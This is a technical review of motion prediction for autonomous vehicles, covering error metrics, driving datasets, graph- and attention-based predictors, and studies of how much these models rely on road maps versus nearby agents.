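# Reliance on road maps and on nearby agents in motion prediction for autonomous vehicles

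## The prediction task, its inputs and its error measures

Motion prediction is the part of an automated driving system that forecasts where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. The vehicle needs this forecast because its own manoeuvres take time, and a gap in oncoming traffic that is open now may close before a left turn is half finished. In the usual design, perception software detects and tracks the surrounding *agents* (moving road users such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians; the term also covers the autonomous vehicle itself). The predictor then estimates their future paths, and planning software picks a trajectory that stays clear of those paths. Yao's *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this one-way order is a simplification. The vehicle's own plan alters what other agents do, and a system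 that ignores this tends to drive too cautiously. Some newer systems train a single network to turn sensor data into a planned trajectory, though the competitive ones typically keep prediction as an explicit intermediate step.

Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

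where $o$ is what the system observed over the last $T_h$ seconds, $f$ is the predictor, and $\hat{s}$ is the future over the next $T_f$ seconds. On the public driving benchmarks $T_h$ runs from one to five seconds and $T_f$ from three to eight. The output is a probability distribution because a car approaching a junction may do any of several things. Most models approximate it with a handful of paths, often six, and a probability for each.

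Motion prediction is easier on benchmarks than on the road. Wang and colleagues note that benchmarks usually assume perfect perception, and that a more accurate predictor does not necessarily make the whole vehicle drive better.

### What goes in

For example, a model might have to predict the path of a car approaching a junction. This car is the *target agent*. Over the last two seconds it has slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second. A side street joins from the right, and a woman has just stepped off the kerb onto the pedestrian crossing at its entrance.

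The car's own recent positions, its *history*, give its speed and heading and show that it is braking. It could be braking for a right turn or a red light, and its history doesn't show where a right turn would lead. The road map shows that one lane carries straight on, another curves off into the side street, and the crossing lies across it. The pedestrian appears in neither the history nor the map. She is part of the *social context*, the information a model receives about *neighbours* (other agents near the target agent). Only this information supports the forecast that the car will begin its turn, stop short of the crossing and then go. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a recorded case of this kind, along with one of a car that pulls out only after an oncoming vehicle turns off.

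*Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Gómez-Huélamo, Conde and colleagues, 2023) sorts learned predictors by how they encode these inputs. An invented scene can be designed so that every input is useful for prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this happens as often in real traffic, and whether trained models use all three inputs when it does.

The word "map" can mean two different things. One is the *HD map* (high-definition map), which stores road geometry to within centimetres and records which lines are lane boundaries, where the crossings and traffic lights are, and which lane leads into which. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the maps for one driving dataset were made. Vehicles with lidar (a laser scanner) drove the roads, ideally at least twice, at no more than 40 km/h, off-peak and in dry weather. Software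 fused the scans into a 3D model accurate to about 10 centimetres, and human annotators then traced the lanes and markings to within one 10-centimetre pixel.

HD maps often come as a *lane graph*, whose nodes are lane segments and whose edges link each segment to its predecessor, successor, and left and right neighbors. Graph-based predictors operate directly on this graph.

A *navigation map*, such as OpenStreetMap, records which roads exist and how they connect, without lane geometry. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) describes such public maps as useful but limited in detail and accuracy. Navigation maps cover far more of the world than HD maps, but either kind can go out of date. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) gives every recorded scenario its own copy of the local map, partly because lanes and crossings at an intersection can change between recordings.

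### How far off is a prediction?

The common accuracy scores compare the predicted paths with the one path that the target agent really took. Let a model output $k$ paths, where path $j$ has the position $\hat{y}_{j,t}$ at each of $T$ future moments, and let $y_t$ be the true positions. Then

$$\text{minADE}_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_{j,t} - y_t \rVert \qquad \text{minFDE}_k = \min_{j \le k} \lVert \hat{y}_{j,T} - y_T \rVert$$

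*minADE* (minimum average displacement error) is the mean distance from the true path along the best of the $k$ predicted paths, and *minFDE* (minimum final displacement error) is the distance at the last point of the best path. Both are in metres, averaged over all target agents. If a model produces more than $k$ paths, only the $k$ most probable count. Chang and colleagues measure minADE on the path with the best endpoint, so their figures can differ slightly from those of other benchmarks.

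On Argoverse, the *miss rate* is the share of cases in which no predicted endpoint lies within 2 metres of the true one. *GC-GAT* (2025) gives the nuScenes version, which counts a path as a miss if any point along it is more than 2 metres from the true position. Ettinger and colleagues set separate tolerances along and across the direction of travel, and these grow with speed and prediction horizon.

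Computing the *off-road rate* requires a map of the drivable area, meaning the surface on which a vehicle could physically drive, but not the true path. *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) defines the rate as the share of predicted paths that do not lie entirely inside that area. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) uses the share of predicted points that fall outside it. The two rates can differ a lot.

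A car starts at the origin, moving along the x-axis at 6 metres per second. The road bends left, with a grass verge 10 metres straight ahead, and the car follows the bend. A model predicts path A, which goes straight on, with probability 0.7, and path B, which follows the bend but is always one metre behind the car, with probability 0.3.

| Time | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
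|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 m | (5, 0) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (9, 4) | (12, 0) | 5 m | (8, 4) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (12, 8) | (18, 0) | 10 m | (11, 8) | 1 m |

With k=1, only the more probable path, A, is scored. Its minADE is (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5 metres, its minFDE is 10 metres, and the case is a miss. With k=2, the errors come from the more accurate path, B, so minADE and minFDE are both 1 metre and the case is no longer a miss. The off-road rate with k=2 is 50 percent when counting whole paths (one of two) and 33 percent when counting points (two of six).

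### The datasets

Six collections of recorded traffic supply nearly all the evidence on what predictors rely on.

| Dataset | Agents and places | Map | History | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | pedestrians, five scenes | none | 3.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Stanford Drone | mainly pedestrians and cyclists on a campus, filmed from above | none, only overhead images | usually 3.2 s | usually 4.8 s |
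| nuScenes | vehicles in Boston and Singapore | HD map | up to 2 s | 6 s |
| Argoverse 1 | vehicles in Miami and Pittsburgh | HD map with lane graph | 2 s | 3 s |
| Argoverse 2 | five types of moving agent, six US cities | HD map with 3D lane graph | 5 s | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, six US cities | HD map with traffic-signal states | 1 s | 8 s |

The datasets also differ in size and sampling rate. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.5 hours of driving, compared with 574 hours for Waymo. It records positions only twice a second, so a two-second history contains only a few points, while the Argoverse and Waymo datasets record ten points per second.

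Both Argoverse datasets and the Waymo dataset were built by searching recordings for events such as turns, lane changes and dense traffic, and discarding most of the rest. Waymo then labelled its tracks offline with software that used sensor frames from both before and after each moment, whereas a car on the road has no access to later frames.

### Constant velocity as a yardstick

The simplest predictor assumes that the target agent will keep its present speed and heading. Path A above is its forecast. The predictor needs no training and uses no map, no information about nearby agents and hardly any history, so any model said to use those inputs ought to beat it.

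A constant-velocity forecast is surprisingly hard to beat on a straight road with steady traffic. If a driver's speed drifts by 0.2 metres per second, the forecast is off by 0.6 metres after three seconds. On a bend, the error grows roughly with the square of time, because a car at speed $v$ on a curve of radius $R$ departs from the straight line by about $(vt)^2/2R$. At 6 metres per second on a 15-metre radius, the forecast is off by 1.2 metres after one second and 10.4 metres after three. Braking causes similar errors even on a straight lane. A car that brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing, slowing from 6 metres per second at a steady 2 metres per second squared, stops after three seconds and 9 metres. The forecast puts it 18 metres ahead, beyond the pedestrian.

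On Argoverse 1, Chang and colleagues report a final error of 7.89 metres after three seconds for constant velocity, against 4.97 for a small recurrent neural network that saw only the target agent's history. *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) reports a final error of 11.21 metres after six seconds for constant velocity on nuScenes, with 14 percent of the forecasts leaving the road. Argoverse 2 has the same six-second horizon, but Wilson and colleagues measured 17.44 metres there, which they attribute to deliberately selecting unusual motion. In the Waymo data, where the selection favours agents that do not drive straight at constant speed, the *average* error of constant velocity for vehicles over eight seconds is 11.0 metres. Because these errors were measured on selected scenes, they are a poor guide to how constant velocity would do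 on an ordinary commute.

In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues predicted the paths of pedestrians in the ETH-UCY data by repeating each person's last observed step twelve times. The average final error, after 4.8 seconds, was 0.83 metres. Two neural models that were then state of the art, also restricted to a single forecast, had errors of 0.91 and 0.94 metres. In one illustrated scene, the baseline's largest error was for a pedestrian who made a sudden sharp turn. Schöller and colleagues argue that nothing in that person's earlier motion indicated the turn.

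### What the scores can conceal

In the example of the car at the bend, the model gave a probability of 0.7 to driving onto the grass, but its error with k=2 was one metre. Neither minADE nor minFDE takes the bad path or its probability into account. Chang and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that one good path and four bad ones get the same score as five good ones.

The best-of-k rule still has a use, because only one future is recorded and a model that correctly allows for both a left and a right turn should not be penalized for the turn the driver did not take. But the rule also rewards random spread, which carries no information about where anyone is going. Schöller and colleagues added noise to the direction of their constant-velocity forecast, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and kept the best of 20 samples, as the developers of generative models did. The average final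 error fell from 0.83 to 0.56 metres. Social GAN, a well-known generative network, averaged 0.60 metres, though it did better on three of the five scenes.

Ettinger and colleagues found the same effect in vehicle data, with minADE falling as they allowed more paths. They prefer mean average precision (mAP), which penalises confident wrong paths and stopped improving at three to six paths. Developers adapt their methods to whichever score a benchmark uses. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) describes how earlier methods adapted their training either to distance scores like minFDE or to scores like mAP, which check whether a path ends inside a window around the true endpoint.

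The off-road rate covers part of the gap because it is computed over every predicted path. However, it does not count a path in the oncoming lane as an error, since that path is still on the road. The lane-heading study shows examples in which a training penalty for leaving the road pushed predictions into oncoming traffic. Map errors also affect the rate. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) traced more than 90 percent of the off-road predictions on its dataset's original scenes to errors in the drivable-area annotation.

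Standard scoring picks the best path for each agent separately, so two cars can both score well with paths that would make them collide. Joint scoring instead picks the best of several predicted scenes, each with one path for every agent. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge uses joint forecasts for two interacting agents over eight seconds.

Averaging errors over a test set can hide how a model performs in rare interactions. Chang and colleagues observe that in any given frame most cars are either parked or moving at nearly constant velocity. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, and a model has an error of 0.5 metres in 990 ordinary cases and 10 metres in 10 cases where a driver yields to someone. Its mean error is 0.595 metres. A second model that halves the error in the yielding cases lowers the mean to 0.545 metres. A third model that reduces the error in every ordinary case by 5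 centimetres, but does not improve on the yielding cases, has almost the same mean as the second. If every ordinary case is a hit, the miss rate is 1 percent for all three models.

Some researchers therefore report the hard cases separately. *SAIL* (2026) sorts test samples by prediction error and gives results for the worst 1 to 5 percent. *GContextFormer* (2025) adds conditional value at risk (CVaR), which focuses on the scenarios a model handles worst. The mAP of Ettinger and colleagues averages over eight shapes of movement, so U-turns count as much as driving straight.

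The same team also estimated how often neighbours matter. They compared a model's forecast for one agent with the forecast it made after also receiving another agent's true future path, and computed the divergence between the two, which is zero if the extra path changes nothing. The divergence was above 50 for 28 percent of agent pairs in the standard validation set and 45 percent in the set built from mined interactions. An average over the standard set therefore gives less weight to cases in which a neighbour's path would change the forecast, and a predictor that got many of those cases wrong could still rank well on it.

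## How graph-based predictors combine lanes and nearby agents

A predictor can use a neighbour's behaviour only if information about that neighbour reaches the part of the network that forecasts the target agent. In most designs since 2020, this information travels over a graph whose nodes are agents and pieces of road. Designs connect these nodes in different ways, and the connections affect how easy it is to tell afterwards what a model relied on.

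### From observed positions to predicted paths

A typical model starts by encoding each agent's history, such as the recent motion of the car slowing towards a junction and of the pedestrian stepping onto the crossing in the side street. *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model called LaneGCN, which takes an agent's displacements from one moment to the next rather than its positions. On the Argoverse dataset, a small network compresses two seconds of displacements into 128 numbers, called the agent's *feature vector*. Training determines what these numbers encode, and none of them has a fixed meaning.

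The model then encodes the road. LaneGCN cuts the centreline of each lane into short straight segments and makes each segment a node, with features based on its length, direction and position. The turn into the side street becomes a chain of nodes that branches off the chain for the lane going straight.

Each node then updates its vector using the vectors of the nodes it shares an edge with, which is called *message passing*. A lane node's vector therefore comes to reflect the road further along. In the fusion step, the car's vector takes in information about nearby lanes and the pedestrian.

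Finally, a decoder turns the car's vector into several paths, often six, and gives each a score. Training usually corrects only the path closest to the one the driver took, a rule known as *winner-take-all*, for the same reason that benchmarks score only the best of k paths.

### Message passing and attention

The simplest update averages over a node's edges:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(W_0 h_i + W_1 \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\right)$$

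Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of nodes with an edge to $i$, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each round moves information across one edge, so after three rounds the vector of a lane node depends on segments up to three edges away.

An average gives every edge the same importance and ignores its type, although the lane ahead and the lane alongside mean very different things to a driver. LaneGCN therefore learns a separate matrix for each of the four edge types:

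$$h_i' = W_0 h_i + \sum_{r} W_r \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} h_j$$

Here $r$ is an edge type, $W_r$ is the matrix for that type, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of nodes that an edge of type $r$ links to node $i$. Because a fast car travels far in three seconds, LaneGCN also passes information 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 segments along a lane in one round.

Even with typed edges, message passing handles some road layouts poorly. *Path-Aware Graph Attention for HD Maps in Motion Prediction* (Da and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a shallow merge, where lanes A and B gradually become one and lane C lies beyond B. A driver in A who wants to move left has to check the traffic in C, because B is by then almost the same lane as A. For that decision, the model should give C all the weight and B none, but ordinary message passing can carry information from C to A only through B. Graph convolution had difficulty learning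 this pattern even on a toy graph with three nodes. Da and Zhang instead compute the weight between two lanes from the sequence of edge types along the paths that connect them.

*Attention* replaces the equal shares of the average with weights that depend on the nodes themselves:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l \in N(i)} \exp\left(q_i^\top k_l / \sqrt{d}\right)} \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

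The model computes a query $q_i$ from the node it is updating, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each connected node. Each connected node's score is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$. A *softmax* exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The message $m_i$ is the weighted sum of the values.

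Suppose the car's query scores 2 with the right-turn lane, 1 with the straight lane, and 0 with the pedestrian. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The message is 0.67 times the right-turn lane's value, plus 0.24 times the straight lane's value, plus 0.09 times the pedestrian's value.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three would leave the weights unchanged. The weights therefore can't indicate that none of the inputs matters. If the pedestrian were the only connected node, her weight would be 1 even if she were walking away from the road.

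### VectorNet, LaneGCN and HiVT

Earlier learned predictors mostly drew the map and tracks as a top-down image and fed it to an image-recognition network. Liang and colleagues argue that drawing the image loses information and that nearness in it is misleading, because adjacent lanes may run in opposite directions and the stretch of lane that matters may be far ahead.

*VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) represents every lane boundary, crossing and agent track as a polyline instead of drawing the scene as an image. A polyline is a chain of short arrows, each storing its start and end points, its type, and attributes such as a timestamp or speed limit. A small network merges the arrows of each polyline into one vector, and a single attention layer then connects every polyline to every other, so one softmax divides attention among lanes and neighbouring agents. In an internal dataset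 from Waymo, where several of the researchers worked, the average scene had 17 map polylines and 59 agent polylines. VectorNet had about 30 percent as many parameters as the best image-based model and needed less than a two-hundredth of the computation to predict one target agent.

LaneGCN keeps the lane graph sparse and fuses it in four steps with the agents, which Liang and colleagues call "actors". Suppose a car has stopped 40 metres ahead in the target agent's lane.

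1. **Actor to lane.** Lane nodes take in information from agents within 7 metres, so the nodes around the stopped car now encode that something is standing there.
2. **Lane to lane.** A second round of message passing spreads this along the lane graph, back to the nodes around the target agent.
3. **Lane to actor.** The target agent takes in the lane nodes within 6 metres. They carry road geometry and also a trace of the stopped car.
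4. **Actor to actor.** The target agent takes in other agents within 100 metres directly.

Information about the stopped car can reach the target agent through the lane graph or directly. When Liang and colleagues added the direct step to a model that had only the agents' histories, minFDE for six paths fell from 1.66 to 1.29 metres. When they added it to a model that already had the other three steps, the error fell only from 1.10 to 1.08 metres. They conclude that the lane graph had already carried much of the information about nearby agents.

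That is plausible, but the numbers also fit another explanation. Tracks of other cars show where the road goes, and a model with a map doesn't need them for that. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2023) removed the first two steps from a LaneGCN-style encoder and found only a minimal loss in performance. This suggests that passing information between cars through the lanes is less important than Liang and colleagues thought, at least in a model that keeps the direct car-to-car step.

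*LaneRCNN* (2021) links agents to the road even more closely by giving each agent its own small lane graph. It stores the agent's motion on the lane nodes and models interactions by passing messages between these graphs.

VectorNet and LaneGCN both centre the scene on one target agent, so forecasting 30 agents well means running the network 30 times. *HiVT* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by describing everything through relative positions, so it can forecast all agents in one pass. For each agent, HiVT first applies attention to the neighbours within 50 metres, separately at each past moment. It then combines these moments over time, adds the lanes around the agent's present position, and finally passes information between all agents in the scene.

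HiVT also deals with the problem that softmax weights always add up to one. After each attention step, a *gate* computes a number between 0 and 1 for every entry of the agent's vector:

$$\hat{z} = g \odot W z + (1-g) \odot m$$

Here $z$ is the agent's own vector, $m$ is the message from its surroundings, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where $g$ is close to 1, the message contributes little. In the HiVT experiments the gate lowered the error only slightly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it helps because some agents barely interact with their surroundings. Removing the first neighbour step raised minFDE from 1.04 to 1.07 metres, a much smaller increase than removing the lanes caused. However, that model still received neighbour information in the last step, so the 0.03-metre increase doesn't measure the full contribution of neighbour information.

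### Pedestrians and mixed traffic

Pedestrians don't follow lanes, and the ETH-UCY pedestrian data contain no lane map, though at least one scene comes with a simple map of obstacles. Pedestrian models therefore represent interaction through distance or learned edges. Social LSTM, an early example, runs a recurrent network for each person and pools the internal states of the networks for people close by. It isn't clear that pooling helped. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trajectron++* that Social LSTM clearly beat the same network without pooling in its original paper, but did slightly worse on average in a later paper from the same group.

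Trajectron++ represents pedestrians and vehicles in one directed graph. An edge runs from agent A to agent B if A is within B's range, which depends on B's type. If vehicles have a range of 50 metres and pedestrians 10 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres from a car can influence the car's forecast without the car influencing the pedestrian's.

For each target agent, the model sums the states of the neighbours in each class, encodes each sum with a small recurrent network, and combines the encodings using attention. Salzmann and colleagues chose a sum because an average discards the number of neighbours, so ten pedestrians with identical motion would look the same as one.

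A separate image network encodes the map around each agent, and the model appends the result to the vectors for history and neighbours. Because there is no lane graph, neighbour information can't travel along lanes as it does in LaneGCN. The network for neighbours has only 8 hidden units, compared with 32 each for the history and the map, but its small vector may still carry important information, such as whether someone is about to cross.

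The decoder also treats vehicles and pedestrians differently. For a vehicle, it predicts controls such as acceleration and steering rate and computes the path from them, which keeps predicted cars from sliding sideways. For a pedestrian, it predicts velocities, since a person can step in any direction. Salzmann and colleagues switched off the map encoder to compare fairly with earlier pedestrian models on ETH-UCY, so those results reflect only past motion and neighbours.

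### One agent at a time or the whole scene

Most of these models make *marginal* predictions, meaning a separate set of paths for each agent. The paths forecast for two cars may therefore collide, and scoring each agent separately does not detect this. A *joint* prediction assigns paths to all agents at once. Trying every combination is impractical, because ten agents with six paths each have about 60 million.

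FJMP breaks the joint forecast into a sequence. Rowe and colleagues write the probability of all future paths $Y$, given the histories $X$ and the map $C$, as

$$P(Y \mid X, C) = \prod_{n} P\left(Y_n \mid Y_{\text{pa}(n)}, X, C\right)$$

where $\text{pa}(n)$ are the agents that influence agent $n$. A classifier first decides for each pair whether the agents interact and, if so, which one influences the other. For training, the influencer is the agent that reaches the point of conflict first. The model then deletes the least certain edge of any cycle, forecasts the agents that nobody influences, and passes their predicted paths on to the agents that react to them.

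On Argoverse 2, this cut the joint final error over all agents to 1.963 metres, from 1.995 metres for a model that forecast all agents simultaneously. For agents that interacted, the error fell from 3.302 to 3.204 metres, a reduction about three times as large in metres but still only 3 percent.

*Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) used a similar factorisation to compare ways of choosing the edges. More often than not, letting the network learn the edges from data alone made the forecasts worse. Well-defined edges, such as those based on which of two agents passes a junction first, often improved the forecasts.

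Mészáros and colleagues also noticed that FJMP's labels leave out some interactions. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb because cars keep coming never crosses anyone's path, so FJMP doesn't label an interaction. To find these cases, they speed up the recorded paths of slow or stationary agents to a normal pace and check whether the paths would have crossed.

### What replaced the early designs

Current predictors still use the vector representation, and several also pass neighbour information through lanes, as LaneGCN did. *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) vectorises the scene as VectorNet did. It first combines agents' motion with the lane information, then passes the result back to the agents. Yao represents both tracks and lanes as polynomial curves instead of chains of points, which reduced computation and made the model more accurate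 on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

The decoder has changed more. Transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers, now typically start with one learned query vector per path, and each query gathers information from the encoded scene. Two paths forecast for the same car can therefore draw on different lanes and neighbours. *Query Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2023) uses such queries to propose rough paths in stages, so the model can use different surroundings for different parts of the future, then refines the paths with a second set of queries.

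Winner-take-all training strongly corrects only the best predicted path, so a model may output six near-copies of one path with scores that are hard to tell apart. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a decoder in which each path depends on those before it, so that later paths can cover other possibilities. A version that forecasts whole scenes won the 2025 Waymo challenge for interacting agents.

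Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) uses joint prediction to control simulated traffic. Its agent model receives a goal for each agent, which a predictor in a vehicle doesn't have, but its components are otherwise familiar. The model encodes each agent's history and each map element as a vector and applies local attention between them. At each step it predicts the next movement of all agents together, choosing from a vocabulary of 2,048 short motion segments. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own vocabulary, so the model handles their differences without separate networks. The new positions then become input for the next step, which lets the agents respond to one another.

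The decoder of *Apollo World* runs three attention steps in parallel for each agent: one over neighbours, one over lanes, and one over points on a rough first forecast. It then concatenates the results. Lanes and neighbours don't compete for attention weight, unlike in VectorNet.

### Where training can favour one source

In all of these architectures, how much a model relies on lanes and on nearby agents is determined by training rather than fixed by the design. Training lowers a loss, which in LaneGCN is mainly the distance between the best predicted path and the true one, averaged over all agents and time steps. Because the loss is an average, the model learns to use information that helps in many cases. The driving datasets include lanes in every scene, and lane geometry helps predict the path of almost every moving car.

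Neighbours that determine what the target agent does are much rarer. In INTERACTION, a dataset with up to 40 agents per scene, Rowe and colleagues labelled 4.5 percent of agent pairs as interacting. Their labels require both agents to pass through the same spot within a short time of each other. A looser rule, which counts pairs whose paths come close at any time, gave 18 percent. By either count, most pairs in the training data contain no interaction from which the network could learn how one agent yields to another. Mészáros and colleagues compensate by weighting the rarer classes differently when they train their interaction classifier.

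In the VectorNet experiments on Argoverse, a single forecast from the target agent's history alone had an average error of 5.24 metres after three seconds. Adding the map cut the error to 3.94 metres, and adding neighbours as well cut it to 3.84. To strengthen the modelling of interactions, Gao and colleagues also tried an extra training task in which the network reconstructed lanes and tracks hidden at random. This lowered the error by 0.17 metres both with and without neighbours, so neighbours still contributed 0.10. Gao and colleagues always added neighbours after the map, so the 0.10 metres is what neighbours contribute beyond history and lanes. In LaneGCN, where neighbours came first, they contributed 0.37 metres.

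Winner-take-all training may further weaken the incentive to use nearby agents. When a car is waiting to turn left in front of oncoming traffic, a model with six paths can include one that goes now and one that waits, so the distance part of the loss will be small whichever the driver chooses. The model needs the oncoming car only to decide which path to score higher. It still needs the lanes to predict the paths themselves, because both have to follow the curve of the turn. Trained models may still take oncoming cars into account, since they also learn from the scoring part of the loss.

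Training a model to match recorded motion doesn't directly penalise collisions, so *Apollo World* adds a final training stage with explicit penalties. Collisions with other agents have a weight of 10, while general deviation from the recorded path has a weight of 0.2. In an earlier stage, some of the lanes are hidden and the model learns to reconstruct them from the surroundings.

### What attention weights don't show

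Attention weights may not fully explain a network's prediction. Gao and colleagues colour lanes and agents by their attention weights and observe that the network focuses on the correct lanes when a car has several options. However, in one of their pictures, the predicted path is inaccurate even though the correct lane has a reasonable weight.

A neighbour with a low weight can still have a large effect, because its contribution to the message is its weight multiplied by its value. In the example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, let each value be a single number for the effect on the car's speed, say −0.5 for the turning lane, +0.4 for the straight lane and −6 for the pedestrian. The contributions are then −0.33, +0.10 and −0.54, so the pedestrian has the largest effect despite having the lowest weight.

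The number of neighbours also matters. An average scene in the Waymo data has 59 agent polylines. If each had a weight of 0.01, no single agent would stand out in a picture of the weights, but together they would hold 59 percent of the total.

A high attention weight doesn't prove reliance either. In a LaneGCN-style model, the lane nodes may already contain information about a neighbour when the target agent attends to them, so a high weight on a lane can partly reflect the car standing in it. HiVT and *Apollo World* normalise each source separately, so a weight of 0.5 on a neighbour can't be compared with a weight of 0.5 on a lane. HiVT's gate may also discard most of the neighbour message.

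A more direct test is to change an input and see whether the forecast changes. Removing the pedestrian from the example makes the softmax divide her weight between the lanes, which then have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The effect on the car's speed shrinks from −0.77 to −0.26, although the pedestrian's weight was only 0.09.

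## Four views of what predictors rely on

Several groups have removed inputs from real models and observed how the forecasts change, but they disagree about what the results mean. Four positions recur in this literature. More than one can be true of the same model, which could depend heavily on the map, make good use of the target agent's history and still mishandle nearby agents.

### Too much trust in the map

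*Beyond ADE and FDE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that current predictors show a "dangerous over-reliance on semantic map data". Without a map, a model can use only past motion and interactions, which Liu and colleagues regard as a different prediction problem. Most evaluations supply a map, so they don't measure how well a model predicts without one, although construction zones, rural roads and remote regions often have no usable map. Liu and colleagues would therefore accept a model for deployment only if it predicts well both with and without a map.

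They expect the danger to be greatest on bends and in crowds. On a bend, the target agent's past motion suggests that it will go straight. In crowds, the extra neighbours might be expected to make up for a missing map, but by their measure the map mattered most in the most crowded scenes. They suggest that additional agents create misleading signals, which the map helps to filter out. The support for this is thin, because when measured in metres, the map helped no more in those scenes than in scenes with a single agent.

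A wrong map may do more harm than a missing one. After a temporary lane closure or a detour, the stored map still shows the old lanes, and *GContextFormer* argues that a model which over-relies on it can fail abruptly and risk a collision. The paper's own model uses no map, so the paper supports this claim with earlier work.

A simple example shows how training could produce such a model. Suppose a predictor estimates a car's sideways position three seconds ahead by combining two guesses, one from the map with a typical error of 0.5 metres and one from the car's own motion with a typical error of 2 metres. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each guess by the inverse of its squared error, so the map gets 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 94 percent, of the weight. If roadworks then shift the lane by 3.5 metres and nobody updates the map, the forecast is 3.3 metres off even when the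 guess from motion is exactly right.

Training on maps that are nearly always right pushes a prediction network in the same direction, though the network doesn't do this calculation explicitly. The 94 percent was correct for the training data but badly wrong at the roadworks. Whether that counts as over-reliance depends partly on how often the vehicle will meet such places.

### Mostly the agent's own past

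Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, note that an agent's history is informative most of the time, while interactions are rare but sometimes crucial. To find out whether models use more than the history, they computed *Shapley values*, which credit each input with the average improvement it brings when added to different combinations of the other inputs. On ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes, even the most helpful neighbour in a scene received almost no credit, about as much as an unrelated agent inserted at random. Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models were not using interactions, contrary to the claims made when the models were introduced.

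The same kinds of model did use information about other players when trained on recordings of professional basketball. The networks can therefore learn interactions, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the data. On the usual driving and pedestrian datasets, learning interactions may improve predictions too little for training to encourage it.

Makansi and colleagues caution that a small score can mean either that a neighbour had no influence on the target agent or that the model failed to learn that influence. A score near zero points to a failure of the model only where the influence is already known to exist.

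They also scored only history and neighbours, so their result does not show how much the models used the map. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* extends the idea to the road. In most of the training samples examined, the history already contained enough information about the future, so a model had little need to reason about the road. The paper offers this as a speculative explanation for why models that almost never leave the road on the benchmark do so when the road ahead is altered. If this explanation is right, these models rely on the map too little, which is nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues fear.

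Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, find that newer models do respond to neighbours, but that some neighbours improve a forecast and many others make it worse. On nuScenes the two effects nearly cancel out. When the team trained the same network from five random seeds, the resulting models agreed on which neighbours helped only slightly more often than chance. On the Waymo data, harmful neighbours did much less damage, and removing all neighbours clearly made forecasts worse.

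Cancellation probably doesn't fully explain Makansi and colleagues' results. Their score counts only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so harmful neighbours could not have directly reduced it to zero. The older models may in fact have benefited less from information about neighbours.

### Other agents as a stand-in for the road

A model might also use neighbours for something other than interaction. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark every agent that could be influencing the autonomous vehicle's driving, then deleted the unmarked ones. The vehicle's true path should not depend on the deleted agents, yet the forecasts often changed. Some broke the rules of the road layout, although the model still had the full HD map and traffic signals.

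One explanation Roelofs and colleagues propose is that the model inferred the drivable area from the other agents. Parked cars line the kerb, a queue marks out a lane, and oncoming traffic shows which side of the road to avoid. These cues nearly always agree with the map in training, so relying on the map instead would do little to improve a network's predictions. This would explain why irrelevant agents affect the model's output. A row of parked cars across the street may not change how anyone drives, but it still shows where the road ends.

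Roelofs and colleagues list three other possible causes:

- The model may have overfitted to coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park.
- Scenes with few agents may be rare in training, so that deleting many agents produces an unfamiliar input.
- Deletions may change which manoeuvres the model covers with its limited number of paths, so that a right turn drops out of the set.

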